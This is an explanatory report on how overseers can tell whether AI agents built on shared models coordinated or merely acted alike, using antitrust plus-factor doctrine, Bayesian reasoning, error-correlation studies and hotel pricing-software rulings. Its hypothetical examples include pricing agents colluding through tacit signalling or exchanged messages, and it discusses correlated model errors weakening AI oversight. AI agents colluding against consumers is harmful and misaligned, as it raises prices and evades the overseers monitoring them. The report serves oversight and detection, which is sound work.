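# Telling coordination from convergence among AI agents that share training

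## The question and why copies of one model act alike

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as buying supplies or fixing software, with little human direction. Many run on the same few models, or on models that rival companies trained on much the same text, and they often make the same choices without any contact. When many agents act alike, whoever oversees them (a regulator, a marketplace, or a company with thousands of agents) may have to decide whether they coordinated or acted alike because of something they have in common.

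On January 14, 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido registered react-codeshift, a package name that nobody had ever published, on npm, a public registry of ready-made JavaScript code. He reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 code repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. His package was empty, but downloads came in and continued at a couple a day, which Aikido attributes to agents working in real projects. Anyone watching the registry would have seen agents, apparently with different owners, request the same odd package on the same day, though nobody had arranged it. A language model had invented the name while drafting instructions for coding agents, and people had copied the file from one repository to the next without checking it.

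A match like this has three possible explanations, which differ in what each agent's act depends on. In *convergence*, a common cause such as shared weights, data, prompts or conditions produces the similar acts, and no agent's act depends on what it expects or sees the others do. The react-codeshift downloads fit this description because each agent followed its instruction file and would have done so if no other agent existed. In *tacit coordination*, each agent acts on what it expects or sees the others do, but they exchange no assurances. For example, two pricing agents might each keep their price high because each has seen the other respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. In an *agreement*, the agents exchange proposals or assurances, directly or through an intermediary, and so commit to a common course. This requires a channel, such as the message boards for AI agents that appeared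 in 2026. "Coordination" covers both tacit coordination and agreement.

In principle, overseers could tell convergence from coordination by changing what an agent believes about the others, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether it acts differently. They can seldom do this to agents already at work, so they have to infer the answer from records. Antitrust courts do much the same when they look for "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond the matching conduct that is more likely if rivals agreed than if they did not.

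The answer matters because the remedies differ. If agents match because of a common cause, moving some of them to another model or rewriting a prompt they all use can break up the match, but cutting them off from one another will not. If they match by agreement, closing the channel they use to communicate can stop it. Tacit coordination needs no message channel, so an overseer has to change what the agents can observe about each other or what they gain by matching. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes one American official worried about a common cause and another worried about coordination. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 of investors herding because they all take the same signal from one base model. Daniel Glad, an enforcement official at the Justice Department, said in 2026 that companies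 should be asking whether an AI tool helps them coordinate with competitors. More varied models might ease Gensler's problem but would probably do little about Glad's, since two quite different models can still watch each other's prices.

### How a model produces an action

A language model is a mathematical function, and its *weights* are the numbers that determine what it computes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, put their number in the hundreds of billions. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a large body of text. They then fine-tune it in a stage called *post-training*, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters are likely to prefer. In this report, a *base model* is the trained model from which people run or adapt several agents, though Hadfield and Koh, like many computer scientists, use the term only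 for the model before fine-tuning. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives: the operator's instructions, which are usually hidden, the user's request, and any documents or results returned so far. A developer makes an *agent* by connecting the model to tools such as a browser or a command line, passing its output to those tools, and feeding the results back in as new text.

The model does not return one fixed answer. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word) it computes a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The *temperature* T sets how random the draw is:

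pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Near T = 0 the top-scoring token wins almost every time, while a high temperature spreads the probability out.

If two agents run on the same weights with the same prompt, and each makes its own random draw, the chance that both pick the same option is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of option i. This is the *independence baseline*, the rate of matching to expect from agents that share a model but act independently of one another. With two options at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the copies match 68% of the time. Halving the temperature raises this to 89%, and doubling it lowers it to 56%. So agents can match most of the time without ever taking each other into account, and the rate depends considerably on the temperature, which an outside observer may not know.

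### Where the similarity comes from

Passwords show the effect of shared weights well, because a good password should never repeat. The security firm Irregular asked several models to generate passwords. TechSpot reported that a batch of 50 from Claude Opus 4.6 contained only 30 different passwords, with one appearing 18 times. Two passwords drawn at random from that batch have about a one-in-eight chance of both being that password. Six characters drawn evenly from the 94 symbols on a keyboard would give some 690 billion possibilities. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* attributes the repetition to the sampling process described above, because a secure generator makes every character equally likely and a language model's probabilities are far from equal. The firm told Gizmodo that neither prompting nor temperature adjustments would fix this.

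Identical prompts are a separate cause of similar behavior, and react-codeshift spread that way, through copied files. Shared inputs can have a subtler effect in benchmark tests. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) checked whether one model's errors on different questions rise and fall together from run to run. The errors showed no detectable structure when the answers were drawn independently, but they did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) or the same worked examples in the prompt. An overseer comparing logs could easily mistake a shared seed for a link between agents.

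Overlapping training data can produce matches between models from different companies without anyone copying a file. *Slopsquatting* (2026), a blog post on invented package names, gives an example from *npm* and its Python counterpart, PyPI. It describes a May 2026 study in which all five models tested made up the same 127 names. Post-training may add to the similarity, since companies use similar methods to train their models to give answers that people rate highly, and some of one model's output ends up in the training data of the next. It is hard to say how much each of these contributes while companies keep their training details private.

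### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists had a name for the general pattern before language model agents existed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

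In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both used humans. One condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first candidate on a ranking is still better on average than the second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates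 are left.

In outline, the proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as a human evaluator. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm prefers a human, because a second independent opinion is valuable. As the algorithm's accuracy rises, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. But a firm using a human does better when its rival also uses one, because the rival then hires fewer of the best candidates. So at that point, two firms using humans do better than two using the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still do worse than if both used humans.

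This example is pure convergence. Each firm's choice is best regardless of what the other does, so neither choice depends on the other, yet the firms end up with the same tool, the same favourites and a worse result for both. Harm to the group is therefore weak evidence of coordination for an overseer. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that the best achievable total value in this setting is at most twice what the firms get in equilibrium, provided each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no bound. Ballestero and colleagues describe a milder case in which two firms' screening agents can read either CVs or reference letters. When the agents read different documents, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69%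 when they read the same ones.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from shared algorithms to shared components such as training data. That raises the empirical question of how alike models are when they are not copies of each other.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two good models will often give the same answer because both are right, so most researchers compare their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models picked at random among the three wrong options.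 On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

Pairs of models from the same developer had a higher match rate, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture was associated with a further 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also matched more often, even with developer and architecture held constant. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Evidently, two agents can be near-copies without anyone outside the companies knowing.

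The chance figures of 33% and 12.7% are too low as baselines, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People fall for the same trick options too. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributed this partly to attractive distractors. Agreement above the chance figures therefore shows that errors cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from shared training and how much from the question.

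Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy without throwing away the correct answers. They call it CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the probability that the two models match if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. c_exp is the matching expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions would match about 65% of the time by chance (both are right 64% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer a little over 1% of the time). If they match 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42, which means they show 42% of the possible matching beyond chance. A κ of 0 means the models' answers are no more alike than those of independent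 models, and a κ of 1 means their answers are identical.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band, so that similarities among one company's models could not drive the result. On two hard benchmarks, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions accounted for little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes but does not prove it. CAPA still assumes that errors are evenly spread, so its absolute values call for some caution and are weaker evidence than the trend.

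Those models are old now, but the pattern has held up. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) with n judges and average correlation ρ, the three opinions are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did on the same items, barely changed the correlation among leading models. Hossain and colleagues also tested one post-training method, GRPO, on three small open models. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so that method alone does not explain the similarity among leading models.

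All this makes "use different models" a weaker remedy than it sounds. In the same study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and Google's Gemini models had 0.40 among themselves. Pairing a leading model with a small open one brought it down to 0.07, but the small ones were much less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why lower correlation may buy little. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both accept is

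p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and only the second term shrinks as the models become less alike. Using simple classifiers that read verdicts from the models' internal activations, they found that pairing across model families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, while shared false acceptances went only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier they rose slightly.

### Open-ended choices and focal points

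Much of what agents do has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, sampled 50 responses per request from each model at temperature 1.0, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the model-and-request combinations. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

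Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier study compared these scores with those for pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which naturally score near zero. They looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request, and 20–32% of those pairs passed 0.8. Some of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. When 15 newer models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their 750 responses compared time to a river. Two of those responses picked at random would both contain the river about 65% of the time.

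Suppose two agents earn a reward if they name the same metaphor, but they cannot talk. River is then an excellent choice because it is a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for parties to choose it without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had no way to arrange a place, and a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth's only advantage over many other places was that each person could expect the other to think of it too.

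Two people may both go to Grand Central because each has a train to catch, which is convergence, or because each expects the other to think of it as a place to meet, which is tacit coordination. Ballestero and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI, and their experiments vary the reward for matching or differing to separate the two cases. In "primary" monoculture, agents give similar answers with no reason to match, while in "strategic" monoculture they adjust how similar they are because matching or differing is rewarded. The researchers also suggest that similar models may have a natural focal point in more situations than people do. If so, shared training makes tacit coordination easy as well as making innocent matches common, so an overseer who learns that two agents are copies of one model has a reason to expect more of both.

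## How antitrust law infers an agreement from circumstantial evidence

Rival companies, like AI agents that share training, can act alike without any contact, because they often have the same costs, suppliers and customers. American courts have been deciding since the 1930s when such *parallel conduct* is evidence of an agreement. They have to, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. A company that raises its prices on its own, however high, ordinarily breaks no law. If it arranges the increase with a competitor, its managers can face up to ten years in prison and its customers can sue for three times the overcharge.

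People who fix prices usually hide it. *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* (Leslie 2025) lists code names, encrypted email and fake trade associations that give rivals an excuse to meet. Direct evidence is therefore rare, and private plaintiffs usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

### Why courts tolerate conscious parallelism

*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) describes two hypothetical companies that make an identical product for $10 a unit. Their combined profit is highest when both charge $25. They announce their prices publicly in each period and have no other contact. One company starts charging $25 and loses every customer to its cheaper rival. Eventually the rival also raises its price to $25, and they split the market. Later, one of them drops to $24.50 and takes all the demand. The other responds by charging $10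 for many periods before returning to $25, and from then on both charge $25.

Companies in a concentrated market can charge as much as a cartel would without promising each other anything. Each keeps its prices high because it recognizes that its best price depends on how the others will respond. Courts call this *conscious parallelism*. It is a form of tacit coordination, and courts do not treat it as unlawful in itself. The legal terms are confusing because, as Page points out in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017), "tacit collusion" is another name for conscious parallelism and so is lawful, while the Supreme Court has said that a "tacit agreement" is unlawful. One federal judge thought the Court had used "tacit agreement" by mistake. Page would keep the term for rivals who deliberately communicate in ways that do not benefit consumers.

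Judges accept that conscious parallelism hurts consumers but tolerate it, mainly because they cannot think of a workable remedy. In 1988 a federal appeals court asked how anyone could order a company to set its prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. The gas stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, made much the same argument when customers accused them of fixing prices, and they won. They said they were few, isolated and open about their prices, and asked whether the plaintiffs would prefer them not to post any. According to Page, the judge and scholar Richard Posner argued for decades that some conscious parallelism should count as an agreement, then changed his mind in 2014 because he came to share an older scholar's doubts about the remedy. Louis Kaplow, another scholar, has made a case similar to Posner's earlier one, but the courts have not accepted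 it.

This reason for tolerating tacit coordination is weaker for AI agents. A court can hardly tell a manager to forget what a competitor charges, but a developer can remove competitors' prices from an agent's inputs or change what the agent gains by keeping its own price high. Removing those prices might also weaken competition, since an agent that cannot see a competitor's price cut cannot match it. Still, an overseer of AI agents may have good reason to look for tacit coordination that a court would have to allow.

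### From *Interstate Circuit* to *Twombly*

In July 1934 the manager of Interstate Circuit, which ran all but one of the first-run movie theaters in six Texas cities, wrote to the local branch managers of eight film distributors. He said he would keep showing their best films at 40 cents or more only if they stopped cheaper theaters from later showing the same films for less than 25 cents or in a double feature. Most of the cheaper theaters charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed both restrictions in the same four cities, with one small exception. They all refused to impose them in the Rio Grande Valley, where the manager's other company had made a similar demand.

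In *Interstate Circuit v. U. S.* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial court's inference that the distributors had agreed with one another, although nobody testified that they had. The letter making the demands named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others were considering the same terms. A distributor that acted alone risked losing the cheaper theaters' business, while all of them stood to profit if they acted together. The restrictions broke radically with past practice, and the distributors' responses matched city by city. The distributors also sent only local managers to testify, although more senior people had negotiated the deals. The Court also held that the distributors did not need to have agreed among themselves, because it was enough that each one knew of an invitation to joint action and took part.

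Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought that each distributor had a sufficient reason of its own to accept Interstate's terms. Interstate paid about 74% of the license fees that the distributors received from theaters in its cities. If a distributor learned that its competitors were accepting the terms, it had to accept them too or lose its biggest customer in those cities.

The letter resembles a prompt that an operator sends to eight agents. If all eight respond the same way, convergence is the obvious explanation. But if the prompt also names all the recipients and makes clear that the plan works only if everyone joins, each agent can act on what it expects the others to do. An overseer who finds a shared prompt should therefore check what information it gives the agents about one another.

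In *American Tobacco* (1946) the Supreme Court repeated that a conspiracy needs no formal agreement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's commentary *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), language in this decision and the earlier one implied that parallel conduct alone could sometimes prove a conspiracy, but the Court pulled back from this in 1954, in another dispute about films. The owner of the Crest, a new theater six miles from downtown Baltimore, had asked each distributor separately for first-run films, and every one had refused.

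The distributors gave much the same reasons. They said the Crest competed with the downtown theaters, so showing a film at both at once made little sense, and an exclusive run at the Crest would draw far fewer people than one downtown. Each distributor could reach this conclusion whatever the others decided, so if the explanation was true, this was convergence. In *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for the distributors. It said that juries may consider parallel behavior as evidence, but that it had never held such behavior to be conclusive proof of an agreement. Earlier rulings that these distributors had conspired over film runs did not settle whether they had done so in Baltimore.

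*Matsushita* (1986) made circumstantial cases harder to bring to trial. American television makers had accused Japanese companies of conspiring to sell below cost, drive the American firms out of business and then raise prices. As Kovacic and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy does not by itself support an inference of conspiracy. The plaintiff must offer evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action. The Court worried that mistaken findings of conspiracy would discourage companies from cutting prices. Kovacic and colleagues argue that this worry should matter less when the alleged conspiracy was to raise prices.

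In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this caution to the start of a lawsuit. Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The Court held that the customers needed to allege facts suggesting an agreement, because parallel conduct might equally come from "common perceptions of the market". The Court was concerned about *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over its records, because it can cost so much that defendants settle weak cases to avoid it. The overseer of a company's own agents may already have their logs and so avoid this difficulty.

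In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation, the EU's term for coordination that falls short of a full agreement, only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. The European Commission had inferred that pulp producers were colluding, partly because they announced similar prices at similar times. After consulting experts, the court found that the openness of the market and its small number of large buyers and sellers could explain the prices. This test is stricter than the American wording, which requires evidence that tends to exclude independent action. Matching conduct by agents that share a base model would almost never prove concertation under this test without other evidence, because shared training is nearly always a plausible explanation.

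### The usual plus factors

Courts have recognized dozens of plus factors, and no opinion lists them all. Page quotes three from *Flat Glass*, a 2004 appeals court decision: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the defendant's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

Evidence of *motive* might show that the companies had much to gain from higher prices and that the market was suited to a cartel. *Conduct against self-interest* means an act that would cost a company money unless its competitors did the same. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* would have lost money if they had imposed the restrictions alone. *Signs of a traditional conspiracy* are evidence that the companies exchanged assurances or otherwise adopted a common plan, even without proof of a meeting or a document.

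The *Flat Glass* court gave most weight to signs of a traditional conspiracy, because motive and conduct against self-interest often show only that conscious parallelism is possible. In the two-company example, both companies have a motive to charge $25. The first to do so also acts against its immediate interest, since it loses all its customers until the other follows. Neither fact distinguishes an agreement from conscious parallelism, which is lawful.

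Conduct against self-interest is harder to interpret among AI agents than among companies. It is difficult to decide what an agent's interest is, and an act that makes no sense for its user might be a mistake that the model makes everywhere, an innocent explanation that is much less common among companies. The repeated passwords from Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would leave users less secure, but the copies had not coordinated. Motive may be easier to check for agents. Courts can take for granted that companies want profits, whereas an overseer can often read an agent's instructions to see whether it stood to gain anything by matching.

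### How much a plus factor is worth

Courts seldom rank plus factors or explain how many are enough. Kovacic and colleagues propose doing so with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. By C they mean *explicit collusion*, an agreement that relies on communication, on payments between the companies, or on both. F is a plus factor, and P[C | F] is the probability of collusion given that factor:

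P[C | F] = p × P[F | C] / (p × P[F | C] + (1 − p) × P[F | not C])

Here p is the probability of collusion before anyone considers the plus factor. It already takes into account the parallel conduct and the kind of market. P[F | C] is how often the factor appears when companies collude, and P[F | not C] is how often it appears when they do not. The ratio of these two is the factor's *strength*:

S = P[F | C] / P[F | not C]

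If O stands for the starting odds against collusion, (1 − p) / p, the theorem simplifies to:

P[C | F] = 1 / (1 + O/S)

Kovacic and colleagues give two examples with made-up but plausible numbers. Both start with a 25% probability of collusion, so O is 3. In the first, a company stops rewarding its sales staff for winning customers and starts rewarding them for keeping prices up. If this happens in 15% of cartels and in 0.1% of cases without one, S is 150 and the probability of collusion rises to 98%. In the second, market shares stay stable. If this happens in two-thirds of cartels and one-fifth of other markets, S is only 3.33 and the probability rises to 53%. Stable shares are much more common in cartels than the change in sales incentives, but they are weaker evidence because they are also common elsewhere.

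An S of 1 leaves the probability where it was, which is one way to read the rule in *Matsushita* about conduct that fits both explanations equally well. An S below 1 counts against collusion. Kovacic and colleagues use the name "super plus factors" for evidence with a very high S, usually conduct that a company would have no reason to engage in by itself. One example is a company knowing the details of a competitor's recent sales, since the competitor had no independent reason to share them. When the competitors are copies of the same AI model, knowing the other's strategy is weak evidence of contact, because one copy may predict it by working out what it would do itself. Knowing what the other copy sold yesterday, and to whom, is much stronger evidence, because neither copy could have learned that in training.

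How high the probability should be before anyone acts depends on the cost of a mistake. If h₁ is the harm of wrongly finding collusion and h₂ the harm of missing it, acting does less expected harm when:

S > (h₁/h₂) × O

Kovacic and colleagues use 90% as a rough threshold for a criminal conviction, which implies that convicting an innocent party is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Suppose an overseer starts with odds of three to one against collusion and thinks that wrongly shutting down a group of agents would also be nine times as bad as missing collusion. To justify a shutdown, the evidence must be more than 27 times as likely if the agents colluded as if they didn't. If reading the agents' logs needlessly is only a tenth as bad as missing collusion, the required ratio falls to 0.3, so the overseer should read them even without a plus factor.

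### What shared training does to the calculation

A common cause can make a plus factor nearly worthless as evidence of collusion, as Kovacic and colleagues show with linerboard, the flat brown outer layer of cardboard boxes. Linerboard machines run at a single speed day and night and typically stop for about ten days a year, so each producer's share of output stays about the same whether or not the producers collude. Stable shares are stronger evidence of collusion in the vitamins industry, where output varies more.

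Shared training can affect AI agents' behavior in the same way that those machines affect market shares. In the stable-shares example, suppose that the companies now use pricing agents built on the same base model, and that the agents' similar habits raise the probability of stable shares without collusion from 0.2 to 0.6. S then falls from 3.33 to 1.11, and the probability of collusion after seeing stable shares falls from 0.53 to about 0.27, which is hardly more than the initial 0.25.

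The other inputs could change too. Similar models may collude more easily and more consistently. If P[F | C] rises from two-thirds to 0.9, S is 1.5 and the result is 0.33. The starting probability might also be higher for copies of one model. If it is 0.4 instead of 0.25, even an S of 1.11 gives a result of 0.43. These numbers are again only illustrative, but an overseer who learns that two agents are copies could reasonably become more suspicious of them while giving less weight to any particular match.

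Kovacic and colleagues set their starting probability of coordination after observing the parallel conduct. An overseer who borrows a figure from markets where such conduct is surprising will start too high. It is safer to set the probability before observing a match. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two agents are coordinating, and that coordinating agents make the same choice 95% of the time. If independent agents would match 20% of the time, one match raises the probability of coordination to 35%. If the agents are copies that would match 68% of the time when acting independently, as in the earlier example with two options, one match raises it to only 13%.

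So P[F | not C] matters a great deal, but it is hard to estimate in antitrust. Records of past cases cover cartels that the authorities caught, which may not be typical, and they contain no innocent companies for comparison. Industries also differ too much for averages across them to be informative, as linerboard and vitamins illustrate. An AI overseer with access to a model and its prompts can estimate this probability more easily by running copies separately and counting how often they match, whereas nobody can rerun the vitamins industry without its cartel.

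### Agreement, tacit coordination or a common cause

Courts have to distinguish agreement from every other explanation for parallel conduct. Conscious parallelism and companies reacting separately to the same conditions are both lawful, so courts treat both as "not C". An overseer of AI agents also has to tell these two apart, because they call for different remedies.

This means comparing three explanations, and the strength of the evidence then depends on which two are in question. Suppose two pricing agents have kept their prices equally high, and an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance of an agreement, a 20% chance of tacit coordination and a 70% chance of convergence. The records then show that when one agent cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then returned to the high price. Let this have a probability of 0.8 under either kind of coordination and 0.05 under convergence,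 where it would have to be a coincidence. Later the overseer finds messages in which the agents propose prices to each other. Let these have a probability of 0.5 under an agreement and 0.02 otherwise, whatever the price records show. With these illustrative numbers, the probabilities change as follows:

| Explanation | At the start | After the price records | After the messages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
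| Agreement | 10% | 29% | 91% |
| Tacit coordination | 20% | 58% | 7% |
| Convergence | 70% | 13% | 2% |

The price records are strong evidence against convergence, with a strength of 16, but they cannot distinguish an agreement from tacit coordination, whereas the messages can. A court would care mostly about the messages, since the price records alone are consistent with lawful conscious parallelism. For an overseer, the price records may be enough to justify changing what the agents can see of each other's prices.

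### Weighing several factors together

Most cases involve more than one plus factor. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, objects that federal courts increasingly consider each factor separately, find it insufficient to prove a conspiracy, and then give it no weight. This goes against *Continental Ore*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision that told juries to consider the evidence as a whole. In Leslie's view, the courts' approach has made price-fixing effectively impossible to prove by circumstantial evidence.

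Simple arithmetic supports much of this complaint. If the odds are three to one against collusion, a factor of strength 2 raises the probability of collusion only to 40%. A judge who considers each factor alone, and discards any that leaves the probability below 50%, would discard four such factors. Yet if the four are independent of one another, both when companies collude and when they do not, their strengths multiply to 16, and together they raise the probability to 84%.

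Leslie also argues for "probative synergy", meaning that each factor becomes more valuable as others join it. Kovacic and colleagues had already given a formula that shows when this is true. Once F₁ is known, what counts is the strength of F₂ given F₁:

S₂|₁ = P[F₂ | C, F₁] / P[F₂ | not C, F₁]

Starting from even odds, two independent factors of strength 4 raise the probability of collusion to 94%. But if F₂ only repeats F₁, then S₂|₁ is 1, and the probability stays at the 80% that F₁ alone gives. Suppose two agents raise their prices by the same amount and write the same explanation for it. If the shared model reliably produces that explanation whenever it raises a price, the matching explanations add no evidence of collusion beyond the matching price increases.

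Factors can also be stronger evidence together than the product of their separate strengths suggests. Suppose colluding agents exchange messages on half of all days and raise prices on half of all days, while innocent agents do each on a quarter of days. Each factor has a strength of 2, and multiplying them gives 4. But if colluding agents raise prices on exactly the days they exchange messages, and innocent agents' price rises are independent of their messages, then seeing both on the same day has a strength of 8.

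Leslie is right that courts should weigh the evidence as a whole, but an additional factor does not always strengthen a case. When motive and conduct against self-interest both result from a market having few sellers, counting them separately counts the same fact twice. This is the best defense of the courts' caution about those two factors. The risk of double counting is greater with AI agents, because a shared model can produce many similarities (the same prices, timing, wording and mistakes) that all have one source.

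Courts can take this reasoning too far. Leslie argues that judges now use conscious parallelism to explain away even evidence that has little to do with market structure. They assume that companies in concentrated markets have no need to conspire because they can watch one another. As a result, conspiracy is hardest to prove in the markets where it is most likely. In practice, such companies often do need to talk. Roche and BASF were the only two makers of one grade of vitamin A throughout the 1990s, but according to Kovacic and colleagues they still needed an explicit agreement to reach monopoly prices. Large customers put contracts out to bid, bluff about competing offers and look for new suppliers, which makes it hard for sellers to keep prices high just by watching one another.

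An overseer could make the same mistake by dismissing messages between copies of one model on the assumption that copies never need to communicate to coordinate. Shared training may explain why two copies charge the same price, but it is a much weaker explanation for why one proposed that price to the other.

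## Court rulings on competitors that share pricing software

Hotels and landlords often use software that recommends what to charge, and competitors often buy it from the same vendor. If their prices then rise together, a court has to decide whether using a common tool is a sign of agreement. An overseer whose agents run on one base model faces much the same question. Two federal appeals courts have ruled in cases about the same hotel software. Guests in Las Vegas lost in August 2025, but in July 2026 guests in Atlantic City won the right to continue their lawsuit.

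### Hub-and-spoke conspiracies

In both cities the guests alleged a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. The hub is a company that deals separately with several competitors, usually as their supplier or customer, and the competitors are the spokes. The *rim* is an agreement among the competitors. In *Interstate Circuit* the theater chain was the hub and the eight film distributors were the spokes. The Supreme Court inferred a rim partly because the letter named all eight distributors.

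An agreement between competitors to fix prices is automatically illegal, even without proof that it did harm. Courts are more lenient about agreements between a company and its supplier, and usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If a hub-and-spoke case has no rim, meaning no agreement among the competitors themselves, all that remains is several companies that each bought something from the same vendor.

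Cendyn, the vendor in both hotel cases, acquired the software's developer, Rainmaker, in 2019. The main product, GuestRev, continuously takes in a hotel's prices and bookings and recommends room prices at least once a day. It can load these recommendations directly into the hotel's system. Only staff with permission to override the software can charge a different price.

### The Las Vegas ruling

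The Las Vegas guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its prices. The trial judge found too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests dropped this claim on appeal. They still argued that the hotels' separate software licenses, taken together, had pushed up prices. Judge Bea (2025) rejected that argument too, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. Each license required a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software. It did not require the hotel to charge the recommended price or prevent it from undercutting competitors.

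Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Suppose such a firm finds that casino guests like to sleep late. Several hotels buy the research and start charging extra for a late checkout. Guests pay more, but the hotels still compete for customers. This is convergence, since each hotel would do the same if no other hotel had bought the research. Bea also held that even if each hotel chose the software knowing that its competitors used it, that would be conscious parallelism, which is lawful.

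The court did not decide whether the hotels had an agreement among themselves. It assumed they had none because the guests had dropped their main claim. Bea noted that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them, which the guests had not alleged. He also left open whether companies restrain trade when they give a vendor binding control over their prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

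### The Atlantic City ruling

The Atlantic City guests kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. A trial judge dismissed it in 2024, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). At this stage of a lawsuit, a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they make an agreement plausible enough to justify discovery. The guests have not yet proved any of the allegations below.

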